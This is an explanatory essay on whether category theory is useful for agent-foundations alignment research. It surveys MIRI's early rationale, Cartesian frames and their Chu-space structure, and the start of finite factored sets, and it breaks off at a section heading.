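# Is Category Theory Useful for AI Alignment Theory?

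## What is category theory, and why was it brought to alignment?

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them and the ways those maps combine. It began in the 1940s in algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes, and spread to most of pure mathematics and parts of computer science, physics and engineering. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Researchers in one strand of alignment, agent foundations, look for exact definitions of agency, goals and reasoning because they believe nobody can guarantee the behaviour of something they cannot define. Since the early 2010s, a small group of researchers has argued that category theory can help supply those definitions. Critics say it mostly restates familiar ideas in harder notation.

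### Objects and arrows

A category consists of a collection of objects and, for any two objects, a set of arrows (also called morphisms) from one to the other. If f is an arrow from X to Y and g is an arrow from Y to Z, they have a composite g∘f ("f, then g") from X to Z. Composition is associative, so a chain of arrows has the same composite however it is bracketed. The only other requirement is that each object has an identity arrow, which changes nothing when composed with another arrow.

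In the standard example, the objects are sets and the arrows are functions, but arrows need not be functions. The whole numbers form a category in which an arrow from m to n means only that m ≤ n, so there is exactly one arrow when m ≤ n and none otherwise. Each number has an identity arrow because n ≤ n, and arrows compose because m ≤ n and n ≤ p give m ≤ p.

A category records the arrows between objects but not what the objects contain. LessWrong's *Category theory*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum where much alignment theory first appeared, compares this to using a program through its interface, where the user knows which inputs and outputs fit together but nothing about the code. Two objects are interchangeable, or isomorphic, when there are arrows both ways whose composites are identities. For example, the sets {0, 1} and {heads, tails} are isomorphic.

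Whether two objects count as the same therefore depends on which arrows one allows. If the arrows are continuous maps, a line one metre long (without its endpoints) is isomorphic to an infinite line, even though their lengths differ. If the arrows must preserve distance, the two lines are no longer isomorphic. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018), a textbook of applied category theory, treats choosing a category as deciding what to preserve. There is no mathematical rule for making that decision, which matters a good deal when the objects are supposed to be agents.

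### Functors and natural transformations

A functor is a map from one category to another. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it preserves identities and composition, so F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f). Between two orderings, a functor is an order-preserving function. One functor from sets to sets sends each set X to the set of finite lists with entries in X, and each function f to the function that applies f to every entry of a list. Applying f to every entry and then g to every entry gives the same list as applying g∘f to every entry, so this functor preserves composition.

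A natural transformation compares two functors F and G that run between the same categories. It supplies an arrow from F(X) to G(X) for every object X. For every arrow f from X to Y, applying the arrow at X and then G(f) must give the same result as applying F(f) and then the arrow at Y. Reversing a list is natural in this sense. If f doubles a number, for example, reversing [1, 2, 3] and doubling each entry gives [6, 4, 2] in either order. Sorting a list of numbers is not natural. If f changes a number's sign, sorting [1, 2, 3] before applying f to each entry gives [−1, −2, −3], but sorting afterward gives [−3, −2, −1]. Naturality makes precise the idea that reversal, unlike sorting, does not depend on what the entries are.

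### Universal properties and duality

A universal property describes an object by how every other object maps to it or from it. The usual example is the product of two sets X and Y, which most textbooks define as the set of ordered pairs (x, y). Category theory defines a product without referring to elements, as an object P with two arrows, the projections p to X and q to Y. For every object W with arrows u to X and v to Y, there must be exactly one arrow h from W to P such that p∘h = u and q∘h = v.

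The set of pairs meets this condition, with h(w) = (u(w), v(w)). Any other set P that meets it must be the same size. Suppose W has a single element, which u sends to x and v sends to y. Each element of P that maps to both x and y gives one choice of h. Since the condition requires exactly one h, P must have exactly one such element for each pair (x, y), so it is the same size as the set of pairs.

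The definition also makes sense where there are no pairs. Take whole numbers as the objects. If an arrow from m to n means that m is less than or equal to n, the product of 4 and 6 is 4, the smaller number. If the arrow means that m divides n, the product is 2, their greatest common divisor.

Duality means reversing all the arrows. This turns the product into the coproduct, which for two sets is their disjoint union. For 4 and 6, the coproduct is 6 when numbers are ordered by size and 12, the least common multiple, when they are ordered by divisibility. The laws of a category still hold when the arrows are reversed, so any theorem that follows from them alone has a dual theorem that needs no separate proof. Sometimes reversing the arrows of one familiar category gives, in effect, another familiar category. LessWrong's entry mentions Stone duality, which links Boolean algebras (structures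 with operations for "and", "or" and "not") in this way to a class of topological spaces.

### Composition and its pictures

Much of the hope for applications rests on the idea of a "compositional" theory, one that lets us compute facts about a whole from facts about its parts and how they are joined. Fong and Spivak open with an example where this is impossible. An observer of a power grid with three sites, a, b and c, records only whether a is connected to c. One set of cables connects a to b, and another connects b to c. The observer records "no" for each set alone, but "yes" when both are in place. Two copies of the first set would also get "no" and "no", but together they would still leave a cut off from c. Since the same pair of records can lead to different results, no rule can compute the combined record from the separate ones. The same problem could arise in an AI system made of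 several components, where each component is safe alone but the whole is unsafe.

Where processes do compose, a string diagram can show it. Boxes stand for processes and wires for what passes between them, read here from left to right:

```
A ───[ f ]─────────── B          A ─────────[ f ]───── B
                            =
C ─────────[ g ]───── D          C ───[ g ]─────────── D
```

On the left f acts before g, on the right g acts before f, and the equals sign means that both orders give the same overall process. Writing ⊗ for "side by side", the law is (1⊗g)∘(f⊗1) = (f⊗1)∘(1⊗g). It holds for all f and g in monoidal categories, which are categories with a suitable side-by-side operation, so sliding a box along its wire is a valid step in a proof. But if f and g are programs that both write to the same file, the order matters and the equation is false. Using the diagram therefore assumes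 that the wires show every way the boxes can affect each other.

### Two ideas from outside category theory

Several formalisms that alignment researchers have built depend on conditional independence. Two quantities X and Y are independent given a third, Z, if anyone who knows Z learns nothing about X from Y; in symbols, P(x, y | z) = P(x | z)·P(y | z). The readings of two thermometers in one room rise and fall together, but someone who knows the room's true temperature learns nothing about one reading's error from the other reading. A causal graph represents variables with arrows from causes to effects and has no loops. In this example, one arrow runs from the temperature to each reading. Each variable has a mechanism that sets it from its direct causes, and the shape of the graph implies which independences must hold. The graph also represents interventions. Someone who warms one thermometer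 in their hand replaces its mechanism, which cuts the arrow from the room's temperature to that reading and leaves the other reading unchanged. Markov categories, whose arrows behave like random processes, recast this material in string diagrams.

The other idea is embedded agency, the situation of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he affects only through the controller and sees only through the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is too small to store a full model of her environment, can reason about and modify herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. The standard theories fit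 Alexei. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, assigns a weight to every computable environment, but it is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments could contain it.

### The reason MIRI gave

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was the main center of agent foundations research. In 2013 a MIRI staff member who posted as Louie published *Course recommendations for friendliness*, a list of 22 subjects to study before working on "Friendly AI", the term then used for aligned AI. Category theory came last, with a two-sentence entry. Louie wrote that it is the precise way to check whether structures in one branch of mathematics represent the same structures elsewhere, and that it might let researchers import tools for "dilemmas in self-reference, truth, and consistency".

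The entries just above it show that he meant the dilemmas raised by Gödel's theorems. The theorems show that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided and cannot prove its own consistency. Louie expected that an AI able to rewrite itself would have to get around these results, because it would need grounds for trusting its next version.

Demski and Garrabrant give an example of the problem. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants only money. It knows its own source code and decides by searching for proofs. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays better, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it, given enough time, and take the $5. P would then be true, the first half because the agent gets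 $5, and the second because a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true in logic. The agent can work this out too, so it can prove that P is true if P has a proof. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. So P does have a proof, and the agent takes the $5. More time to search would not prevent the mistake, because the agent makes it by finding the proof.

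There was some reason to hope that category theory could help. In 1969 F. William Lawvere found a single categorical argument behind many of the classic self-reference results. For sets, it shows that if the elements of A can name every function from A to B, then every function from B to itself leaves some element fixed. Negation on {true, false} leaves nothing fixed, so the elements of a set can never name all of its yes-or-no properties, which is Cantor's theorem. Versions of the argument in other categories yield results of Gödel and Tarski. This explains why the obstacles look so alike, but it doesn't remove any of them, as Louie wanted to do.

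The entry was a weak argument for category theory because it named no tool to import and no problem that an imported tool had solved. Later in 2013, a reader asked beneath Nate Soares's review of the list's category theory textbook (So8res (2013), in *Book Review*) what the book had to do with Friendly AI, and the only reply quoted the same two sentences. The list's criterion for inclusion was also loose. MIRI later replaced the list with the *MIRI research guide*, which describes the old criterion as subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, and its own as prerequisites directly necessary for understanding MIRI's active research.

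### Agency and abstraction

Since 2013, the case for category theory has split into two claims that people often conflate. One is that category theory can help define what an agent is and where it ends and its environment begins, without assuming that the two are cleanly separated. The best-known attempt uses Cartesian frames. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) adopts Cartesian frames because they divide the world into agent and environment while keeping the agent part of the world. They are also Chu spaces, which category theorists already knew about.

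The other claim is that category theory can be used to state when an abstraction, or coarse description of a system, is faithful to a detailed one. This was the subject of "Finding the Right Abstractions", a summit in May 2021. Hirsh recounts that it grew out of exchanges between MIRI and the Topos Institute, a research institute for applied category theory. The two claims are related because Emmy is smaller than her world and so needs coarse models of it. Demski and Garrabrant also count moving between levels of description among the open problems of embedded agency.

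A theory of abstraction and a definition of the boundary between agent and environment still need separate evidence. The theory could work for gases and bridges without including any agents, and a good definition of the boundary could leave open which coarse models an agent should trust.

### Four ways a piece of mathematics can be useful

Category theory could be useful to alignment in at least four ways: as a language, a way to transfer results between fields, a source of theorems, or a design for software. It has been useful in all four ways outside alignment.

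Category theory gave mathematicians a language in which "natural" has an exact meaning. Every finite-dimensional vector space V has a dual V*, the space of linear measurements one can make on V, and V* has its own dual, V**. All three have the same dimension, so they are isomorphic. But matching V with V* requires an arbitrary choice, such as a set of coordinates, while matching V with V** does not. Mathematicians had sensed this difference but had no definition for it until natural transformations supplied one. According to *Tight limits and completions from Dedekind-MacNeille to Lambek-Isbell* (2022), natural transformations were the main purpose of the paper that introduced categories and functors.

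*Informal Data Transformation Considered Harmful* (2020) notes that category theory began in algebraic topology, which also provides a simple example of using a functor to carry results from one area of mathematics to another. No continuous map sends every point of a disc to its rim while keeping the rim's points fixed. This is awkward to prove directly but easier with a functor called the fundamental group, which sends each space (with a chosen base point) to a group recording the loops in it. The circle's group is the integers, which count how many times a loop winds around. The disc's group has only one element, because every loop in a disc shrinks to a point. If the map existed, including the rim in the disc and then applying the map would give the identity on the circle. Functors preserve composites and identities, so mapping the integers to the one-element group and then back to the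 integers would have to leave every integer unchanged. But this sends every integer to zero, so the map cannot exist.

Some theorems of category theory have very short proofs. An object is terminal if every object has exactly one arrow to it; among sets, the one-element sets are terminal. Any two terminal objects Z and Z′ are isomorphic. To prove this, take the arrow a from Z to Z′ and the arrow b from Z′ to Z. Then b∘a is an arrow from Z to itself, and the only such arrow is the identity, so b∘a is the identity. By the same argument, a∘b is the identity on Z′. Fong and Spivak show that products are terminal objects in a suitably chosen category, so this proof also establishes that products are unique up to isomorphism in every category that has them. There are deeper theorems, many of them about adjoint functors, which generalise inverse functions. According to *Informal Data Transformation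 Considered Harmful*, category theory derives much of its utility from adjoint functors.

The software example is databases, where Fong and Spivak treat a schema as a category, with tables as objects and columns that point from one table to another as arrows. The data is then a functor from the schema to sets. Suppose a machine has seven states, stored in a table called State, whose column "next" sends states 1 and 2 to 4, 3 and 4 to 5, 5 to itself, and 6 and 7 to each other. Drawing this machine requires a different schema, with a table of vertices, a table of arrows, and columns "source" and "target". A functor from the drawing schema to the machine schema sends both tables to State, "source" to the identity, and "target" to "next". Composing this functor with the data fills the new tables with seven vertices and seven arrows, each arrow running from a state to its successor. Any equation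 between paths in the new schema holds automatically, because functors preserve composition.

None of these successes is evidence for the others, because each depends on something different. A language succeeds if people can say precisely what they could only say loosely before. The stated goal of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Category Theory for Scientists* (2013) is to prove that category theory is a powerful language for scientific models, and the course could meet that goal without producing any new predictions. Carrying a result from one setting to another is harder, because it requires a functor that preserves the feature one cares about and a problem that somebody can solve in the new setting. Functors themselves are easy to construct. One that sends every object to a single point and every arrow to that point's identity satisfies both functor laws but carries no information about the original.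 A commenter under So8res's review made a similar complaint about a well-known paper by John Baez and Mike Stay that links physics, topology, logic and computation. The commenter found the connections impressive but too shallow to do much with beyond giving their general form.

Theorems that hold in every category are too general to distinguish an agent from a thermostat by themselves. For example, terminal objects are unique up to isomorphism whether the category consists of sets or of numbers ordered by ≤. Distinguishing agents requires added assumptions about them, and any useful conclusions may then come from those assumptions rather than from category theory. A database migration can also be flawless even if every record is false. Louie hoped in 2013 for the import of tools, which even a good, clear categorical definition of an agent would not provide by itself.

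## What do Cartesian frames say about agents?

Cartesian frames describe what an agent can do without fixing the agent's boundary in advance. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) criticizes traditional models for taking the agent and its environment as given, with a fixed relation between inputs and outputs, and for assuming one way of dividing the world into variables. He starts instead from a set of possible worlds. Each frame is one way to divide responsibility for which world comes about between an agent and an environment, and the same set of worlds can have many frames. A company might be the agent in one frame, while in another the agent is only its sales department and the rest of the company is part of the environment.

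A frame over a set of worlds W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and a·e is the world that results from a and e. The definition does not include goals, probabilities or time. When A and E are finite, the frame is a matrix like the payoff table of a two-player game, with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each of the environment's, and worlds as entries instead of payoffs.

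### An agent with an umbrella

Garrabrant's running example is an agent that sees the weather before it leaves the house. The four worlds are ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun).

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| carry | ur | us |
| don't carry | nr | ns |
| carry only in rain | ur | ns |
| carry only in sun | nr | us |

A property of the world is a set of worlds. "It rains", for example, is the set {ur, nr}. The agent can ensure a set S if some row lies entirely inside S, because choosing that row leads to a world in S whatever the environment does. It can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S, and it controls S if it can do both.

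Observation is harder to define, because a frame contains no sensors. Garrabrant treats observing S as being able to act differently depending on S. The agent observes S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option a that means "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". In symbols, a·e = a₀·e in every column e where a·e is in S, and a·e = a₁·e in every other column.

W has 16 subsets, so we can work out all four families for the umbrella agent by hand.

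| The agent can | Sets of worlds | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ensure | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us}, every set of three worlds, and W | 9 |
| prevent | the same four pairs, every single world, and the empty set | 9 |
| control | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us} | 4 |
| observe | {ur, nr}, {us, ns}, W, and the empty set | 4 |

The agent controls whether it has an umbrella, and also whether its umbrella matches the weather. It observes whether it is raining, because the matrix has a row for every policy that maps the weather to carrying or leaving the umbrella. If we delete the last two rows and change nothing else, the agent can only carry the umbrella or leave it, whatever the weather. The only sets it then controls are {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, and the only sets it observes are the trivial ones, W and the empty set.

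The matrix does not distinguish basic actions from policies built out of them. We can treat "carry" as basic and build "carry only in rain" from it, or we can start with "match the rain" and "match the sun" and build "carry" as the policy that follows the first when it rains and the second when it doesn't. Garrabrant counts this neutrality as an advantage because he wants to derive actions from the theory rather than assume them.

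The definitions work less well for rare events, because a one-in-a-billion column counts as much as a likely one. Garrabrant adds a third column for a meteor that hits the earth before the agent is born, with the world m in every row. Every row now contains m, so the agent cannot prevent any set that contains m or ensure any set that omits it, and therefore controls nothing. It also "observes" the meteor, since its choices make no difference in that column and every conditional policy works there by default. Garrabrant suggests either counting what the agent can ensure as its output, or considering the agent under the assumption that no meteor comes.

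### Why no agent observes what it controls

The main theorem of the opening post is that if E is non-empty, no set is both observable and controllable. Suppose an agent both controls and observes S, and pick any column e. Since the agent controls S, it has an option a₁ that ensures S and an option a₀ that prevents it. Since it observes S, it also has an option a that copies a₀ when S holds and a₁ when S doesn't hold. If the world a·e is in S, it equals a₀·e, which is outside S. If a·e is outside S, it equals a₁·e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such agent.

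The condition on E is needed because when E is empty, there are no columns to check, so an agent with at least one option controls and observes every set.

The argument applies even if there is only one column where the agent can bring about both S and its opposite. So when S is observable, each column lies entirely inside or entirely outside S, and the environment alone determines whether S holds. The converse fails for the agent that can only carry the umbrella or leave it. The environment alone determines the weather, but the agent lacks the options it would need to respond to it.

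The theorem sounds strange at the extremes, since one would expect an all-powerful agent to be all-seeing. An agent with a single row is a bystander that observes everything and controls nothing. An agent that picks freely among the four worlds, in a frame with only one column, controls every set except W and the empty set, and observes only those two. Garrabrant replies that "observe" here means "can condition its choices on", and nobody can freely condition a choice on a fact that the same choice settles. He takes the result as a hint about the direction of time, with what an agent observes coming before what it controls.

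The proof has the same structure as the diagonal arguments behind Cantor's and Gödel's theorems, in which something is set up to disagree with itself. But Cartesian frames avoid the contradiction by excluding the situation that leads to it. If a program reads a reliable prediction of its own output and can do the opposite, the theorem implies that the prediction is not an observation in this sense. The theorem does not determine what the program should do, which was the difficulty for the agent choosing between $5 and $10.

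### Arrows between frames

So far there has been no category theory. It comes in when we compare frames over the same W. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F back to E, such that

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f for every a in A and f in F.

The agent of C can then stand in for the agent of D. When it picks a, it plays g(a) against D's environment f, which produces the same world as playing a against h(f) in its own frame. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who summarised the series in his *Alignment Newsletter*, calls a morphism an interface.

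A morphism runs from the agent that cannot respond to the weather to the umbrella agent. The function g sends "carry" to "carry" and "don't carry" to "don't carry", and h sends each kind of weather to itself. No morphism runs in the other direction. Only the rain column contains rainy worlds, so h would again have to send each kind of weather to itself. Then g would have to send "carry only in rain" to a row with the entries ur and ns, and the smaller matrix has no such row.

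This suggests reading a morphism from C to D as "D's agent is at least as strong as C's". Part of this reading can be proved. If every entry in row a of C lies in S, then every entry g(a)⋆f in the corresponding row of D equals a·h(f), which is in S, so D's agent can ensure whatever C's agent can. But morphisms can go both ways between frames with different possible outcomes. For example, they do so between the frame with rows (w₀, w₀) and (w₀, w₁), where agent and environment can together produce w₁, and the frame whose only entry is w₀. The reading then makes each agent at least as strong as the other, even though w₁ is impossible in the second frame.

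Morphisms compose, with the g's composed forward and the h's backward, and the pair of identity functions is the identity morphism. Frames over W therefore form a category, written Chu(W) because frames are Chu spaces. Garrabrant gave Chu spaces a new name because he interprets them as statements about agency, and because this interpretation raises different mathematical questions.

Transposing a frame's matrix swaps the agent and the environment, giving another frame, the dual C*. Transposition also reverses every morphism, since (g, h) becomes (h, g). Every general result about agents therefore has a corresponding result about environments.

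### Sums and products

Two small frames show how the basic operations work. In both, the agent's rows are "carry" and "don't carry". The rain frame's only column is rain, with entries *ur* and *nr*, and the sun frame's only column is sun, with entries *us* and *ns*.

The product C & D has agent A×B and environment E⊔F, the disjoint union. The environment determines which of the two frames applies, and the agent must choose an option for each in advance. For the rain and sun frames, this gives four rows, one for each pair of options, and two columns, one for each kind of weather, which is the 4 by 2 matrix we started with.

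The sum C ⊕ D swaps the roles. Its agent is A⊔B and its environment is E×F, so the agent picks which frame to play. The sum of the rain and sun frames has four rows and one column, with entries ur, nr, us and ns. This is the all-powerful agent, which chooses both the weather and whether to carry an umbrella.

In Chu(W) these two operations are the categorical product and coproduct. The product's agent is the strongest one that is weaker than both original agents, and the coproduct's agent is the weakest one that is stronger than both.

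Products give a second definition of observation. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a reference list for the series, includes it among several. Under this definition, S is observable in C when C is equivalent to a product C₀ & C₁, with all the worlds of C₀ inside S and all the worlds of C₁ outside it. For example, the umbrella agent observes rain because its frame splits into a rain frame and a sun frame. I think this is the best single case for the categorical approach to frames, because it shows that observing a fact amounts to playing one of two separate games, with the environment determining which. The definition by conditional policies doesn't make this clear.

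*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) restates the other definitions in terms of morphisms. Let 1_S be the frame whose agent has one row and whose columns are the worlds in S. The agent of C can ensure S exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S to C, because such a morphism picks out a row of C and matches each of its entries with a world in S. Garrabrant also claimed that the agent of a sum controls exactly the sets that at least one of the original agents controls. Ramana Kumar replied with a counterexample that uses only two worlds. The umbrella frames are another counterexample. The agent of the rain frame cannot prevent {ur, nr} and the agent of the sun frame cannot ensure it, so neither controls the weather, but the agent of their sum does.

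### Duplicate options and coarser worlds

If two rows of a matrix are identical, the agent gains nothing by having both. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if deleting duplicate rows and columns makes them the same up to relabelling. Almost everything in the theory holds up to this equivalence, which is looser than isomorphism.

Duplicates appear naturally when we describe the world in less detail. Let p be a function from W to a set V of coarser worlds. Applying p to every entry of a matrix turns a frame over W into a frame over V. Suppose V records only whether the agent gets wet, so that nr goes to "wet" and the other three worlds go to "dry". The umbrella matrix becomes:

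| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| carry | dry | dry |
| don't carry | wet | dry |
| carry only in rain | dry | dry |
| carry only in sun | wet | dry |

The first and third rows are now identical, as are the second and fourth, so the frame collapses to two rows. For an agent that cares only about staying dry, always carrying an umbrella is equivalent to carrying one only when it rains.

This change of description is a functor from Chu(W) to Chu(V). The proof just applies p to both sides of the equation that defines a morphism, so knowing that it is a functor adds little here. More surprisingly, if an agent observes a property in the detailed description, it still observes it in any coarser description that can express it, but it can also observe a property in a coarser description and not in the detailed one. Garrabrant explains this in *Functors and Coarse Worlds*.

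We can see why by refining the umbrella worlds so that each also records which of the four policies the agent followed. There are now eight worlds, one for each cell of the matrix. To observe rain, the agent needs an option that gives the same world as "carry" when it rains and the same world as "don't carry" when it is sunny. "Carry only in rain" no longer does this, because its worlds record a different policy. So the agent stops observing the weather, even though its eyes and umbrella are the same as before.

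The same argument applies to any frame in which every cell holds a different world. If the agent has at least two options, it can observe only what is true in all of those worlds or in none of them. This matters for embedded agents because a complete physical description of the world would include the state of the agent's memory. Observation in Garrabrant's sense then exists only relative to a description that omits some of this detail, and the theory does not determine which details to omit.

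### Teams and subagents

Standard game theory treats players as separate and has no ready way to represent one player as part of another. Garrabrant devotes much of the series to this problem. He proposes representing a team with the tensor, C ⊗ D, whose agent picks an option from A and an option from B together. The difficulty is defining the team's environment, because each member's original environment included the other member.

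Shah's example is a button that Alice and Bob can each press. The only worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed". From Alice's point of view, Bob is part of the environment.

| | environment presses | environment doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| Alice doesn't press | pressed | not pressed |

Bob's frame is the same with the names exchanged. As a team they should have full control of the button, so the team's frame should have two distinct options and a single column.

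The tensor defines the team's environments as the morphisms from C to D*. Each morphism consists of two functions. One gives the environment Bob faces for each of Alice's options, and the other gives the environment Alice faces for each of Bob's. The two functions must always agree on the resulting world. If Alice presses, the button is pressed even if Bob holds back, so Bob must face an environment that presses. The same holds for Alice when Bob presses. If both hold back, the functions can agree in two ways. Either both people face an environment that doesn't press, or both face one that does.

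In the second case, somebody else has pressed the button. As Shah says, we cannot rule out a third person, Charlie, from the two frames alone. After we delete duplicates, the tensor of Alice's and Bob's frames is Alice's frame. So in the tensor, Alice and Bob together cannot guarantee that the button stays unpressed.

Garrabrant calls such extra columns spurious environments and introduces sub-tensors to deal with them. A sub-tensor drops some columns of the tensor, provided that each member's frame can still be recovered up to equivalence. Here it may drop Charlie's column, and the team then has full control. If the worlds record who pressed the button, the tensor has only one column, so none needs to be dropped.

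Under the general definition, C is a subagent of D if, for every column e of C, some morphism (g, h) from C to D and some column f of D satisfy h(f) = e. In other words, every situation C's agent could face comes from standing in for D's agent in some situation D's agent could face. An equivalent definition uses only arrows. Let ⊥ be the frame with a single column in which the agent picks any world in W. The morphisms from C to ⊥ correspond one-to-one with the columns of C, and C is a subagent of D when each of these morphisms factors through D, meaning it is a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥.

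*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes two special cases that make the idea of a subagent usable. An additive subagent has the same environment but fewer options, like an agent that has made a commitment. For example, an agent that can only choose to always carry an umbrella or never carry one is an additive subagent of an agent that can also choose based on the weather. A multiplicative subagent is a member of a team. If the team's options are pairs (x, y) and its environment is Z, the member who picks x faces an environment made up of y and Z.

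The decomposition theorem for Cartesian frames states that every subagent is a member of a team that has made a commitment. In the proof, the choices of the subagent and the other members jointly determine which option the larger agent takes. The commitment is to delete any options that no combination of these choices produces, which leaves a team that includes the subagent.

Garrabrant also uses subagents to recover a notion of time. Shah explains this with a chess game in which Alice plays white and each of her options is a complete strategy. She cannot observe Bob's first move in this frame, because her own first move cannot depend on it. If we move the choice of her first move into the environment, an operation called externalizing, the remaining agent makes all of Alice's later moves and can observe Bob's first move. Repeating this gives a sequence of subagents that control less and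 observe more as the game goes on.

### How much depends on Chu spaces?

Much of the theory uses only the matrix. The four families of sets, the incompatibility theorem and the dependence of observation on the level of description all use rows, columns and entries, so a reader could follow them without knowing what a category is.

Sums, products and duals come from the theory of Chu spaces, which is closely tied to linear logic, a logic that treats assumptions as resources that get used up. One can write each out as a matrix, but the category explains why these are the right operations and why they come in mirrored pairs. Defining subagents through ⊥ also makes it obvious that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent, since one factors the morphism twice.

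The tensor is a more mixed case. It was a ready-made operation from another field, of the kind Louie had hoped for in 2013, and it almost describes a team. But it gave the wrong result for the button, so Garrabrant had to add a condition of his own.

None of these results relies on a difficult theorem already known about Chu spaces. Garrabrant and colleagues present most of the theory to philosophers through matrices and leave the categorical details to an appendix. They prove the decomposition theorem from definitions that use sets of options rather than from the definition that uses arrows. They leave to future work how far an independent categorical foundation would streamline the proofs. Cartesian frames are good evidence that category theory is useful as a language, but weak evidence for the other three ways it might be useful.

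Shah's reaction also suggests this. One of his tests for foundational work is whether someone can explain its key results without esoteric notation, and he thought the series did very well by this test. He mostly skipped the proofs but could still reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems. But he found the general definition of a subagent so unintuitive that he left it out of his summary.

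### Aims and uptake

Shah warned readers not to expect a novel result that "tells us how to look at a neural net and find agents within it". This is because a frame assumes that the agent can choose, so someone has to decide what its options are before applying the theory. Shah illustrates this with a deliberately unnatural frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while in the environment the ice sheets melt or don't. If the atmosphere traps sunlight and the ice sheets melt, the world is hot; if only one of these happens, it is neutral; if neither does, it is cool. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral and can prevent it from being hot, though it controls nothing. All the definitions apply, and none of them rules out the atmosphere as an agent.

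Garrabrant had not promised such a test. He gave three reasons for writing the series. First, he wanted to share a perspective he had found useful for thinking about other MIRI researchers' work, which he thought mattered more than the mathematical structure. Second, he wanted collaborators. Third, he hoped that a decent-sized group would do "normal science" with frames, using them as readily as the standard picture of an agent exchanging actions and observations with its environment.

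Some readers valued the perspective. Shah liked being able to compare different ways of drawing the boundary around an agent, and said the link between observation and control was new to him. In LessWrong's review of the posts of 2020, Ben Pace endorsed *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* mainly for capturing the philosophically important idea that having more agency means being able to force more facts to be true. He added that he understood the mathematics only after several readings, with the help of some examples.

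Smaller-scale technical work followed. In February 2021 Stuart Armstrong showed how to treat Cartesian frames as instances of his "generalised models", which also form a category. A reader began to formalise the series in higher-order logic, a language used by proof-checking software, but ran into the problem that there are too many possible frames to form a set. Garrabrant thought that little would be lost by using only finite frames.

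The 2021 paper presents the theory to philosophers. It proposes using frames to study whether the best act in a simplified decision problem remains the best in a more detailed one, and whether rational individuals can form an irrational group. It does not settle either question. It also leaves open how to add probabilities, which a frame needs to express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility.

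By then Garrabrant had published his next formalism, finite factored sets, in May 2021. Later writers have continued to refer to frames, including in a 2022 series on the boundaries of agents, the 2024 work on simulated optimizers, and a November 2025 post on AI safety interventions. These references show that the writers had frames in mind, which is roughly what Garrabrant's first aim required. His hope for normal science is harder to meet, because people would have to use frames to prove things they could not have proved as easily without them.

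## What do finite factored sets add, and are they category theory?

Cartesian frames describe what an agent can control or observe, but they represent time only indirectly, through sequences of subagents. Garrabrant's next formalism, finite factored sets, is built around time. A finite factored set is a finite set of possible worlds written as a product of components called factors. The factors show which facts about a world depend on the same sources and which facts one could settle before others.

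In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) uses this structure to infer the order of events from statistics. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already shown how to do this with causal graphs, and Garrabrant wanted to do it with fewer assumptions.

### What causal graphs can infer

The shape of a causal graph implies that some variables are independent of others, and d-separation is the test for finding out which. Take two variables and all the paths between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A set Z of other variables can block a path in two ways:

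- The path passes through a member of Z, and the arrows on either side do not both point into it.
- The path passes through a collider, which is a variable that both neighbouring arrows point into, and Z contains neither the collider nor anything downstream of it.

Z d-separates the two variables if it blocks every path between them.

In the thermometer example, the only path between the two readings runs through the room's temperature, and both arrows point away from it. So the temperature d-separates the readings. As an example of a collider, suppose either rain or a sprinkler on a timer can wet a lawn. Rain and the sprinkler are independent. But someone who sees a wet lawn and learns that the sprinkler was off can conclude that it rained, so rain and the sprinkler are dependent given the state of the lawn.

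By a standard theorem, Z d-separates X and Y exactly when X and Y are independent given Z in every probability distribution that fits the graph. To infer a graph from data, one also assumes that the independences in the data come from the graph and not from coincidence. This assumption is called faithfulness. For example, suppose rain and the sprinkler are independent, each is correlated with the wet lawn, and there are no hidden common causes. Then both arrows must point into the lawn, so one can infer their direction without an experiment.

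With only two variables, the method cannot determine the direction of causation. If X and Y are independent, the graph has no arrow between them. If they are dependent, X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or something else may cause both. All three graphs fit the data equally well.

Garrabrant points out that Pearl's method relies both on statistics and on somebody having already divided the world into variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom will reason from the wrong variables, and the method cannot correct this. Rohin Shah motivates the work by comparing it with deep learning, where a network learns useful features from data, so engineers don't have to supply them. It is hard to avoid choosing variables by including every one that can be defined on the set of worlds, because many of these are functions of one another and Pearl's method has no good tools for inferring time among such variables.

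### Partitions, factors and histories

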